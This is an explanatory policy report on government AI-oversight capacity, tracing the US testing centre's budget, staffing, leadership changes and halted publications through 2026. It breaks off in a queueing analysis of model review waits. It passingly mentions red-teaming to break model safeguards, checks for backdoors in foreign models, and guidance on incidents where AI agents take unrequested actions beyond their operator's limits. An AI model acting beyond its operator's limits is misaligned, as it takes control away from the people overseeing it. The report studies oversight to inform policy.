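# Does Cutting Government AI-Oversight Capacity Make Countries Fall Behind in Safe AI Development?

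## What AI-oversight capacity is and what falling behind means

According to one argument in AI policy, a country that cuts its government's capacity to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) will fall behind other countries in developing AI safely. The argument depends on an assumed chain of causes. A government with fewer experts learns less about what AI models can do, so its officials miss a danger, restrict something harmless, or keep companies waiting for an answer. These mistakes and delays then hold back innovation, and the dangers that officials missed reach the public.

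In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first government bodies for testing advanced AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have since set up similar bodies. In June 2025, CIO Dive reported concern that proposed budget cuts and staff departures were weakening NIST, the standards agency that houses the US body.

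*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that much of the expertise on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, is held by the companies that build them. This gap between what companies and governments know about the models is usually called information asymmetry. Better information helps officials decide when to write rules, which may entrench bad policy if they come too early and may leave people exposed if they come too late.

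However, any step in this chain can fail. A government that loses its own experts may still learn from companies, private testers or allied governments. Knowledge makes little difference if officials cannot act on it. A slow government decision delays a company only if the company has to wait for it.

### The six components of capacity

Oversight capacity is a government's ability to find out what AI systems can do and to act on what it finds. It has six components. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) illustrates most of them. The figures below for staff, money and computing power come from the institute's description of itself.

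- Staff: UK AISI employs more than 100 technical specialists.
- Money: it has £66 million per financial year.
- Computing power: it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources.
- Access to models: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared frontier models with it before release, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.
- Legal power: the European Union's AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act against companies, whereas UK AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model.
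- Independence: a testing body has this if it can publish a result that embarrasses a company or a minister.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the defence think tank RUSI recommends a shared vocabulary for how much access testers have to a model: black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, a tester can only put questions to the model and read the answers. White-box access lets the tester examine its inner workings, and grey-box access is somewhere in between.

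Independence is the hardest component to define, because companies are not the only ones with an interest in the result. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that an oversight body also needs independence from the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI's benefits. The US centre, now called CAISI, says its staff, for example, both evaluate American models for security risks and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. These jobs may never conflict, but an unwelcome finding about an American model could give foreign regulators a reason to act.

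An oversight body can lose one component of its capacity and keep the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days. During that time the institute still had its specialist staff and ample budget, but it did not have the newest models to test.

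Capacity can also shrink relative to what is needed without any cuts, because models keep improving. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that UK AISI has itself reported model capabilities beyond the expertise of its evaluators. A team that was adequate for the models of 2024 may be too small, or have the wrong skills, for those of 2026.

Capacity is hard to judge from a list of institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of countries, scores government resources on criteria such as a permanent body, a public budget, staff training and a published audit. These criteria are sensible and easy to verify, but a country could meet all four and still be unable to test a frontier model.

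### Capacity is different from stringency

Stringency is how much the rules require of companies, such as whether they must test a model before release or report accidents. A government can have strict rules and little capacity, or the reverse.

Aviation and medicines are familiar examples of strict rules with an able regulator, where officials can refuse a product and check the maker's evidence. Few such arrangements exist for frontier AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models.

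Yet the EU is closer to having strict rules it lacks the capacity to enforce. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI Office short of the specialists it needs, especially on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). For comparison, it cites METR, a research organisation with 30 staff working solely on the risks of such agents. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a regulator with this kind of shortage can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent.

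Britain combines light regulation with the capacity for oversight, at least for frontier AI. It has no statute on frontier AI, but it has UK AISI. The United States had much the same combination in April 2025, when *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that both countries' institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable experts.

Britain also offers an example of light regulation combined with weak oversight capacity. The country relies on its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, but many of them lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to do so, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. A single label for a whole country can therefore mislead.

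Much of the debate about "cutting AI oversight" confuses capacity with stringency. A government that repeals a reporting duty lowers stringency but keeps its testers. If it dismisses the testers instead, companies must still file reports, but nobody in government can check them. Expecting lighter rules to speed up innovation is therefore not a reason to dismiss the testers, and evidence that government experts are useful is not evidence for strict rules. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) concludes that anyone comparing countries has to assess legal force separately from resources and implementation.

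Capacity and stringency overlap a little, because legal power is part of capacity and usually comes in the same statute as the duties on companies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law that help illustrate the distinction. A power to obtain models or halt a deployment would be capacity, because it would add to what the government can do. A requirement that companies produce evidence of safety before release would be stringency. Compulsory incident reporting would be both, because it would burden companies and give the government information.

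### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, whatever its official name. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their core work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work.

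An institute first chooses which models to test, since it can't test them all. In its first months, the British institute chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely available they would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The model's developer then gives the testers access, before release if it has agreed to do so.

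Staff then test the model in several ways. In automated tests, they give it large sets of questions or a task to complete with software tools, such as finding a marker hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, human experts try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. An uplift study measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

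Time is short before a release, so UK AISI works in tiers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, gives the timings:

| Tier | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | New attack strategies, close reading of individual results, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
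| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The light tier needs few resources, but the institute has low confidence that it shows the most a model can do. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly, and ruling that out takes people who know how to prompt it better, train it further or connect it to the right tools. Losing experts would reduce the institute's knowledge most directly here, because it could keep running its automated tests but would probably underestimate the models.

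Testers report their results to the company, which can fix the problems they found, and to the government. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Some results also reach the public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British institute and the US centre then called CAISI jointly tested a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

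The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and was not responsible for companies' release decisions. A regulator, by contrast, applies the law to companies and can penalise those that break it. The EU's AI Office combines the two roles, since it has an AI safety unit and also enforces the AI Act.

Most governments have kept the roles apart. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacked the power to act on its own findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sees this as a weakness because voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor action when the government's assessment differs from the company's. But Araujo and colleagues argue that having no regulatory duties helped the early institutes stay small, move quickly and avoid much political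 friction. They also think it likely that being part of government helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused risked tougher enforcement later. If that is right, an institute with no powers still depends on another body's powers, and its negotiating position weakens once companies stop expecting legislation.

### Three meanings of falling behind

A country can fall behind in AI capability and industry, in the safety of the AI it builds or uses, or in influence over international standards. Losing experts would affect each through a different mechanism.

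Capability and industry are the easiest to measure. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and 59 notable American models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite independent assessments that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026. Oversight capacity affects such figures only indirectly. Officials may speed companies up or slow them down. They may also affect demand, if the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is right that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it.

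Safety is harder to measure, and countries often use AI that they did not build. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of other countries' law. Better testing in Britain therefore makes users there safer mainly when an American company chooses to act on the results. If the United States tested its models less thoroughly, users of those models everywhere would face some of the risk. The United States could then become less safe without falling behind, because the countries it is compared with would have become less safe too.

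A country has influence over standards when other countries adopt its methods for testing and documenting AI. Governments openly compete for this influence, and CAISI's tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This is probably where falling behind is linked most directly to expertise, since somebody has to write the methods. The US centre's draft on how to run uplift studies is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

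Britain trails badly on one of these measures and leads on another. It attracted $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $109.1 billion in the United States, and most of the models its people use come from abroad. Yet the Commons committee calls it a global leader in AI security research, and foreign governments test models with its software. It is much less clear whether this makes British users any safer. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but when a company fixed one, users in every other country benefited too.

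## How US oversight capacity changed from 2023 to 2026

Much of the argument about cutting oversight concerns the United States, because most of the leading AI companies are there and the government's AI testing centre has had a turbulent three years. The government did not dismantle the centre, although press reports have called it "gutted" and "sidelined". Its yearly appropriation did not fall, and its staff were still testing new models in the summer of 2026. It mainly lost its leaders, much of its freedom to publish, and its independence from the White House.

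### The founding and the revoked executive order

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that required companies training the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The institute itself relied on voluntary agreements and signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. That year it also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, and NIST released the institute's first draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks.

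When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order. This did not close the institute, because the order had not created it. But the revocation ended the companies' reporting duty, which made the rules less stringent and deprived the government of a source of information.

A separate Biden directive had made the institute the government's primary point of contact for voluntary testing of models before and after release. Trump ordered a review of that directive too. His administration kept the role, describing the renamed body in June 2025 as industry's primary point of contact for testing.

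### The layoffs feared in 2025

The US AI Safety Institute's leader left in February 2025, and its staff did not attend that month's AI summit in Paris. Shortly afterwards, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, which would leave the institute "gutted".

The figure of 497 covered all of NIST, not just the AI institute. Axios reported that it included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises the American semiconductor industry, but gave no number for the AI institute. The institute was still at risk because the cuts targeted probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. It was only about fifteen months old and probably had many of them.

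Sources later told Axios that technical staff, including everyone at the institute, might be spared "for now". They also said that the institute's work on national security risks was continuing and that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary commitments. By then, layoffs had begun elsewhere in the Commerce Department, including at the CHIPS office.

Another round of layoffs came in October 2025, during a government shutdown. The White House budget office put the number across the Commerce Department at about 600, while a department official put it closer to 440. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025), fewer than 40 were at NIST. The NIST layoffs affected one programme that helps small manufacturers and another that promotes good management. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs.

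The number of people the centre lost is harder to establish. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions departures without counting them. The best evidence that the centre kept much of its expertise is *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the summer of 2026 in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. It reported that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety.

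These accounts suggest that the mass dismissal feared in February 2025 largely missed the testers, but that some people left anyway. None of them gives a headcount from before and after, which matters because a small team can lose a lot of knowledge through a few resignations. Transformer also put UK AISI's staff at more than three times the centre's, which implies that the centre employs dozens of people rather than hundreds.

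### Two changes of name

In May 2025, the administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities, a source told Axios (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June, NIST (2025) announced that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would instead turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped "safety" from the name and would stay within NIST.

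Lutnick presented the new centre as a place where somebody could check whether a model was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute had never regulated anyone, so this was less of a change than it sounded. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name.

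The new name may have helped the institute survive. A spokesperson for Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had told Axios that the committee's Republicans saw the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" Senator Todd Young, a Republican who wanted to establish the institute in law, had already offered to change its name to satisfy objectors.

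The list of tasks changed the centre's emphasis. It directs it towards "demonstrable risks", such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The centre also has to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and track how American and rival systems compare. Some of this is ordinary safety testing, and some is closer to gathering intelligence on competitors.

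The centre's second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed very little. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the 2025 text, with "SI" in place of "AI".

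### The money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also received a $10 million loan, split over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, according to Transformer. The loan brought its 2026 total to about $15 million.

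| Fiscal year | Yearly appropriation | Additional loan money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None reported |
| 2025 | $10 million | None reported |
| 2026 | $10 million | About $5 million |

In November 2026, the month after fiscal 2027 began, the Associated Press still reported the centre's allocation as $10 million a year. A House bill would raise this to $20 million.

The centre's funding was flat for two years and then rose by about half, at least temporarily, which is hard to call a cut. But a flat budget buys less each year, and the centre's workload grew as models became more capable and its new mission added testing foreign systems.

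Salaries are a particular problem. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". A two-year loan helps only a little, because it is a poor basis for offering permanent jobs.

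### Changes of director in 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had previously run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that, according to a Commerce official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. If so, his departure was less disruptive than Burns's removal. However, a congressional letter in August cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men.

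Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre while keeping his main job. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November. The centre spent several months without a full-time leader to recruit staff, negotiate with companies or argue for it within the government, while the White House was rewriting its policy on testing.

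### The halt to published assessments

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under it, companies could choose to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before wider release. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order assigned work to a new group that the centre was already doing.

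The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

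The instruction came as officials worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can do might help an attacker choose which model to use. That is a reasonable argument for withholding dangerous details, but a weaker one for withholding whole assessments.

The first objection in Congress came from Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president. In a letter released on 30 June, he asked for the centre to resume publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's published work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter, which is addressed to Cairncross and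 Kratsios at the White House, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

The halt was partial. On 17 July the centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. It also found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out the same month.

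Both of these models are Chinese, so an unflattering report on either would not embarrass any American company or official. The centre's reports on them are therefore weak evidence that it could still publish a result that was unwelcome in the United States.

Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about reports that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, he pointed out, the centre was supposed to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate". He gave Lutnick until 1 September to justify the halt, the changes of director, and the removal of a web page about testing agreements.

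In May, the Commerce Department took down the web page describing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and two sources told Transformer that testing of frontier models was continuing as before. But outsiders could no longer read on the site what the companies had agreed to.

The centre also continued to publish guidance. In October, NIST and CISA released ten voluntary practices, developed with the NSA, for companies that train or test AI agents. They cover incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) summarises the last two practices as notifying the government and sharing information publicly. In November, the centre published its draft on uplift studies, *Towards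 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026).

The halt in publication mainly affected the centre's assessments of particular models, so the Associated Press's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. As of 5 December 2026, the November draft was the centre's newest item on NIST's list of AI news, and the list included no model assessment later than the one of Kimi K3. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, but it gives no sign that regular publication has resumed.

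### The move towards the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, did not name the officials. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

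The same story suggests that White House influence over the centre was already several months old. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month the White House removed Burns and two months before Cairncross helped stop the reports. The invitation would explain why Budd wrote to both men in June.

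In November the Associated Press said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It is unclear whether this arrangement carried out the October plan or was a looser substitute for it. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this happening. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because Transformer found that the centre, despite its expertise, had been only peripherally involved in the government's main decisions on particular models earlier in the year. The arrangement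 could get the centre's findings to the people who make those decisions, even if it weakens the centre's independence.

### Which components of capacity shrank

Sorting these events by component gives a mixed picture.

| Component | What changed by late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Some departures, number unknown; no permanent director since July | Down, probably modestly except at the top |
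| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Flat, then up |
| Computing power | No reported figures | Unknown |
| Access to models | Testing continued under voluntary agreements, with more companies than in 2024 | Steady or up |
| Legal power | The centre never had any; companies' duty to report test results ended in 2025 | None throughout |
| Independence | Officials halted most model assessments and brought the centre closer to the White House | Down sharply |

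The appropriations and changes of director in the table are well documented. The evidence for the halt and the new reporting line comes largely from anonymous sources, although letters from both parties and the small number of publications since June are consistent with the halt.

"Reduced capacity" is therefore a fair description only if it is clear what was reduced. There is good evidence that the public and other researchers learn less from the government's AI experts than they did in 2024, but not that the government fired those experts or slashed their budget. The government itself may know as much as before, or more, since the testing continued and the NSA gained a role in it.

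The United States appears to have kept most of its AI testers since 2025, so its experience cannot show what happens when a country loses them. It is a better test of what happens when the testers stay but lose their director and can no longer publish freely, though by December 2026 those conditions had lasted only about six months.

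## The case that losing expertise slows both safety and innovation

Critics of the layoffs planned in February 2025 were warning about a loss that largely did not happen, so much of their case is a prediction. They argued that the country would become less safe and that its AI industry would suffer, though not all of them made both claims.

*AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025, Fortune) quotes Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, who said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needs to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, extended the argument to industry and called the cuts "a gift to China". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said only that eliminating the institute would do nothing to make American companies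 more competitive, which is a weaker claim than saying it would hold them back. A former senior Commerce Department employee told Axios that there might be no short-term impact, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous later.

Three think tanks have developed the argument further: the Institute for Progress, the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In its strongest form, the argument is that officials will make decisions about AI whether or not they understand it, and if they understand it poorly, they will miss some dangers and overreact to others. Both mistakes can hurt the industry, because an unforeseen accident may lead to harsher rules than careful testing would have. Lost expertise could do this harm through seven mechanisms, some much better supported than others.

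### Officials who know less than the companies

AI companies compete with each other, so they keep much of what they know about their newest models secret. The Institute for Progress argues that officials therefore depend on infrequent briefings, which tend to be general and sanitised. Specific questions go unanswered, such as whether AI systems already running on classified government networks have exploitable weaknesses.

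The institute's main example is the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Although the government had more than a year of warning, the White House had to assemble a task force in a few days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks later.

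Testing could have given these agencies more time to prepare. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, points out that cheaper and openly downloadable models usually gain an ability soon after a leading model does. A government that tests the leading models therefore learns what many more people will soon be able to do. The report also expresses doubt that companies will keep volunteering information. One developer reportedly received legal advice not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because that might expose it to liability or regulation.

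However, the response to Mythos is good evidence against this mechanism. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department blocked it and Fable, another Anthropic model, by imposing export controls. According to Transformer, those tests had little influence on the outcome, which a group of senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders fought over. Part of the government had the knowledge, but the decision-makers apparently didn't rely on it. A larger centre might have helped CISA, but it would not have made the president's advisers use its findings.

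### Skills that leave with the tester

Running a good evaluation takes judgement. The Institute for Progress describes testers who try a model with different software tools to find the setup in which it performs best. They then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem, or failed only because the question was flawed. People probably learn most of this by doing it, and a manual would capture only part of what they know.

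The government can easily lose such people. Egan and colleagues note that testing a frontier model requires the same expertise as training one, which pays better. The best-paid AI evaluation job in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget submission had a salary of $164,000. In November 2025, OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus equity, for a job on its evaluation team.

In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2025) argues that layoffs also deter future recruits, who can see that the jobs are insecure. Frazier compares the roughly 500 planned dismissals at NIST with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022. This comparison exaggerates the loss of AI expertise, because many of the people due to be dismissed were not AI experts.

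A tester who leaves government for a company still knows how to test models, so the country has not lost the skill. Frazier thinks dismissed staff could reshape the private sector, especially if they cluster at a few companies or found new ones. That might even speed up innovation.

The government could also buy the expertise back. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's standards for testing models. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. The government would still need in-house experts to tell whether a contractor's work is any good. Egan and colleagues also support using the centres only as a supplement to in-house experts, but on the grounds that much of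 the relevant information is classified. That reason is not very strong, because the centres already handle sensitive government data.

### Shared standards

If every company designs its own test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each pays for the work and nobody can compare the results. A public body can do the work once for everyone. Reeve Givens described the AI Safety Institute's role in roughly these terms, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites NIST's successful encryption standards as a model. The administration seems to agree. At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick praised the standards-based approach to cybersecurity and said he wanted a similar "light-touch model" for AI.

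In a related argument, Frazier predicted that the layoffs would persuade state legislators that the federal government was too weak to enforce any AI law, and that they would pass more laws of their own. Dismissing federal experts would then increase regulation and leave companies facing a patchwork of rules. But states were already considering AI bills before the layoffs were expected. Egan and colleagues cite counts of up to 700 such bills in 2024, though critics consider these counts inflated. The states were probably reacting more to the lack of a federal law than to any lack of federal experts.

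OpenAI has asked for both a stronger centre and relief from state laws. In an October 2025 filing, it urged the government to offer companies protection from liability, including from state rules, so that more of them would work with the centre (Axios, 2025). OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, calls for permanent legal status for the centre, enough funding, faster hiring, competitive pay and access to classified computing facilities. In the same paper, OpenAI also asks Congress to override state laws that cover the same frontier risks.

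OpenAI's support for strengthening the body that tests its models is significant, but it is also partly self-interested, because the company would benefit from the rest of the package. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the plan explains how to override state laws in far more detail than it explains the measurement methods on which everything else depends.

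Industry could also write many of these standards without the government. The Institute for Progress concedes that companies already excel at testing general capabilities, and it would assign few government staff to that work. The case for a public body is stronger where a test requires secret knowledge. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models. But that agency is part of the Department of Energy, so its expertise would survive even if the Commerce Department lost all its testers.

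### Public trust

People who distrust AI may be slower to use it, and a serious accident could turn them against it altogether. Egan and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew survey in which twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. They argue that credible oversight would make people more willing to adopt AI.

Their favourable example is aviation. Until 1958, several agencies and the military shared oversight of American aviation and often got in each other's way. Egan and colleagues credit the Federal Aviation Administration, the single regulator that replaced this arrangement, with reassuring passengers and making the industry's growth possible. When Congress abolished controls on fares and routes in 1978, it kept the safety regulator. They admit that the comparison is imperfect because AI, unlike an aircraft, is not specialised and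 does not fail in obvious ways.

People who make this case point to nuclear power as a warning. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years. The Federation of American Scientists also cites Three Mile Island as an example of how one incident can devastate a whole sector.

But the nuclear example also counts against the argument. The United States already had a specialist nuclear regulator in 1979, and Egan and colleagues themselves note that the reactor's containment worked as designed and nobody died, but public support still collapsed. Expert oversight may prevent an accident, but it does not reliably preserve trust after one. It also cannot do much for trust if the public never sees the results. In June 2026 the administration told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments, although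 two on Chinese models still came out in July.

### A seat where international standards are written

If other countries adopt American methods for testing AI, American companies will already comply with them. Getting those methods adopted requires people to attend international standards meetings and draft the technical text. The Institute for Progress estimates that a centre with $26 million a year could send only a small team to international standards bodies, whereas one with $84 million could lead them.

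Egan and colleagues warn that the EU and China are filling the gap. In July 2025, major American companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to document and evaluate their models. That month, China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, that would set global standards.

The EU's experience suggests that this kind of influence depends less on experts than the argument assumes. American companies signed the European code although the EU's AI Office was short of specialists, presumably because they want to sell in a large market with a binding law. The EU has also fallen behind in building AI despite its influence over the rules. Egan and colleagues report that European organisations' share of the world's notable models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. They blame regulation for part of the decline, but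 that concerns how strict the rules are rather than how much expertise the government has.

### The time needed to rebuild a team

A government that dismisses its AI testers cannot replace them quickly. The Federation of American Scientists sets out a timetable for expanding the centre. In the first six months, officials would find interim money and computing facilities. Special hiring powers would follow in the next six months. Between months 12 and 18, the centre would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff and begin building a secure computing facility. It would reach full capacity only after that.

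A smaller team can start faster. The original institute was testing models within about a year of its announcement, so a country that lost its testers might be able to resume useful evaluations, though not the most sensitive ones, about as quickly.

AI changes a great deal even in a year. Egan and colleagues calculate that the length of software task AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's executive order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan it commissioned. A rebuilt team would have to learn how to test models quite unlike those its predecessors knew. The time needed to rebuild is therefore one of the better reasons to keep a team, even if its current work has little influence. Jim Secreto, a former Commerce official under Biden, similarly told Axios in 2025 that an administration that wants a different policy still needs technical staff to carry it out.

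### When fewer reviewers mean longer waits

A shortage of experts can slow innovation most directly by creating a backlog of model reviews. This can happen only where there is a release gate, a rule or practice that prevents companies from releasing a model until a government body has reviewed it.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government has such a gate. Let λ be the average number of models that arrive for review each year, and μ the average number that the reviewers could handle if they were always busy. In the simplest model of a queue, one team reviews the models in order of arrival. Arrivals are random and the reviews vary randomly in length (technically, the arrivals follow a Poisson process and the review times an exponential distribution). The average time from submission to result, in years, is then:

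1/(μ − λ)

With nine models arriving per year, the results are:

| Reviews possible per year (μ) | Spare capacity (μ − λ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 1.3 months |
| 12 | 3 | 4 months |
| 10 | 1 | 12 months |
| 9 or fewer | None | Keeps growing |

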